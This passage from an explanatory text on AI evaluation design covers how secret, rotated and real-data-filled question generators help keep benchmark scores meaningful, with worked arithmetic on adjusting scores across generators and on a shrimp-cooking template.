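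A secret generator is also hard to check. The questions in GSM-NoOp were not public, so the researchers who doubted them had to write substitutes. An evaluator can let an independent group inspect the generator and its verifier, then publish both when retiring the test.

*Rotating generators* means replacing the generator at regular intervals, so that skill specific to the old one no longer helps. Scores are hard to compare across the change. Suppose three older systems average 70% on the old generator and 64% on the new one. The evaluator might conclude that the new generator is 6 points harder and add 6 points to every new score. But if 4 points of the systems' old average came from skill specific to the old generator, the new one is only 2 points harder, and every adjusted score is 4 points too high. The evaluator should therefore use reference systems finished before the old generator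 existed. Rotation also achieves little if the same team writes every generator in the same style, because developers can learn that style.

Finally, a generator can take some of its content from the real world. The cooking template could use quantities from recipes and the sizes of actual pans. Its author would then soon notice that the template leaves out part-filled pans. Even with the template's own lists, 78 of the 105 combinations of total and batch size leave a pan part-filled, and the template's conditions exclude all of them. To include them, the author has to round up the number of batches in the answer rule. For example, a cook who peels 7 shrimps a minute and then cooks them in batches of up to 30, at 5 minutes per batch, needs 10 + 3 × 5 = 25 minutes for 70 shrimps.

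Filling templates with real data also causes problems. Recipes on the web may be in a model's training data, so the evaluator should prefer material that appeared after the model was finished, such as this week's prices or timetables. Odd or missing values can produce questions without a sensible answer, which makes the verifier harder to write. Real quantities also change only the values in the blanks, so a system can still fit the template.
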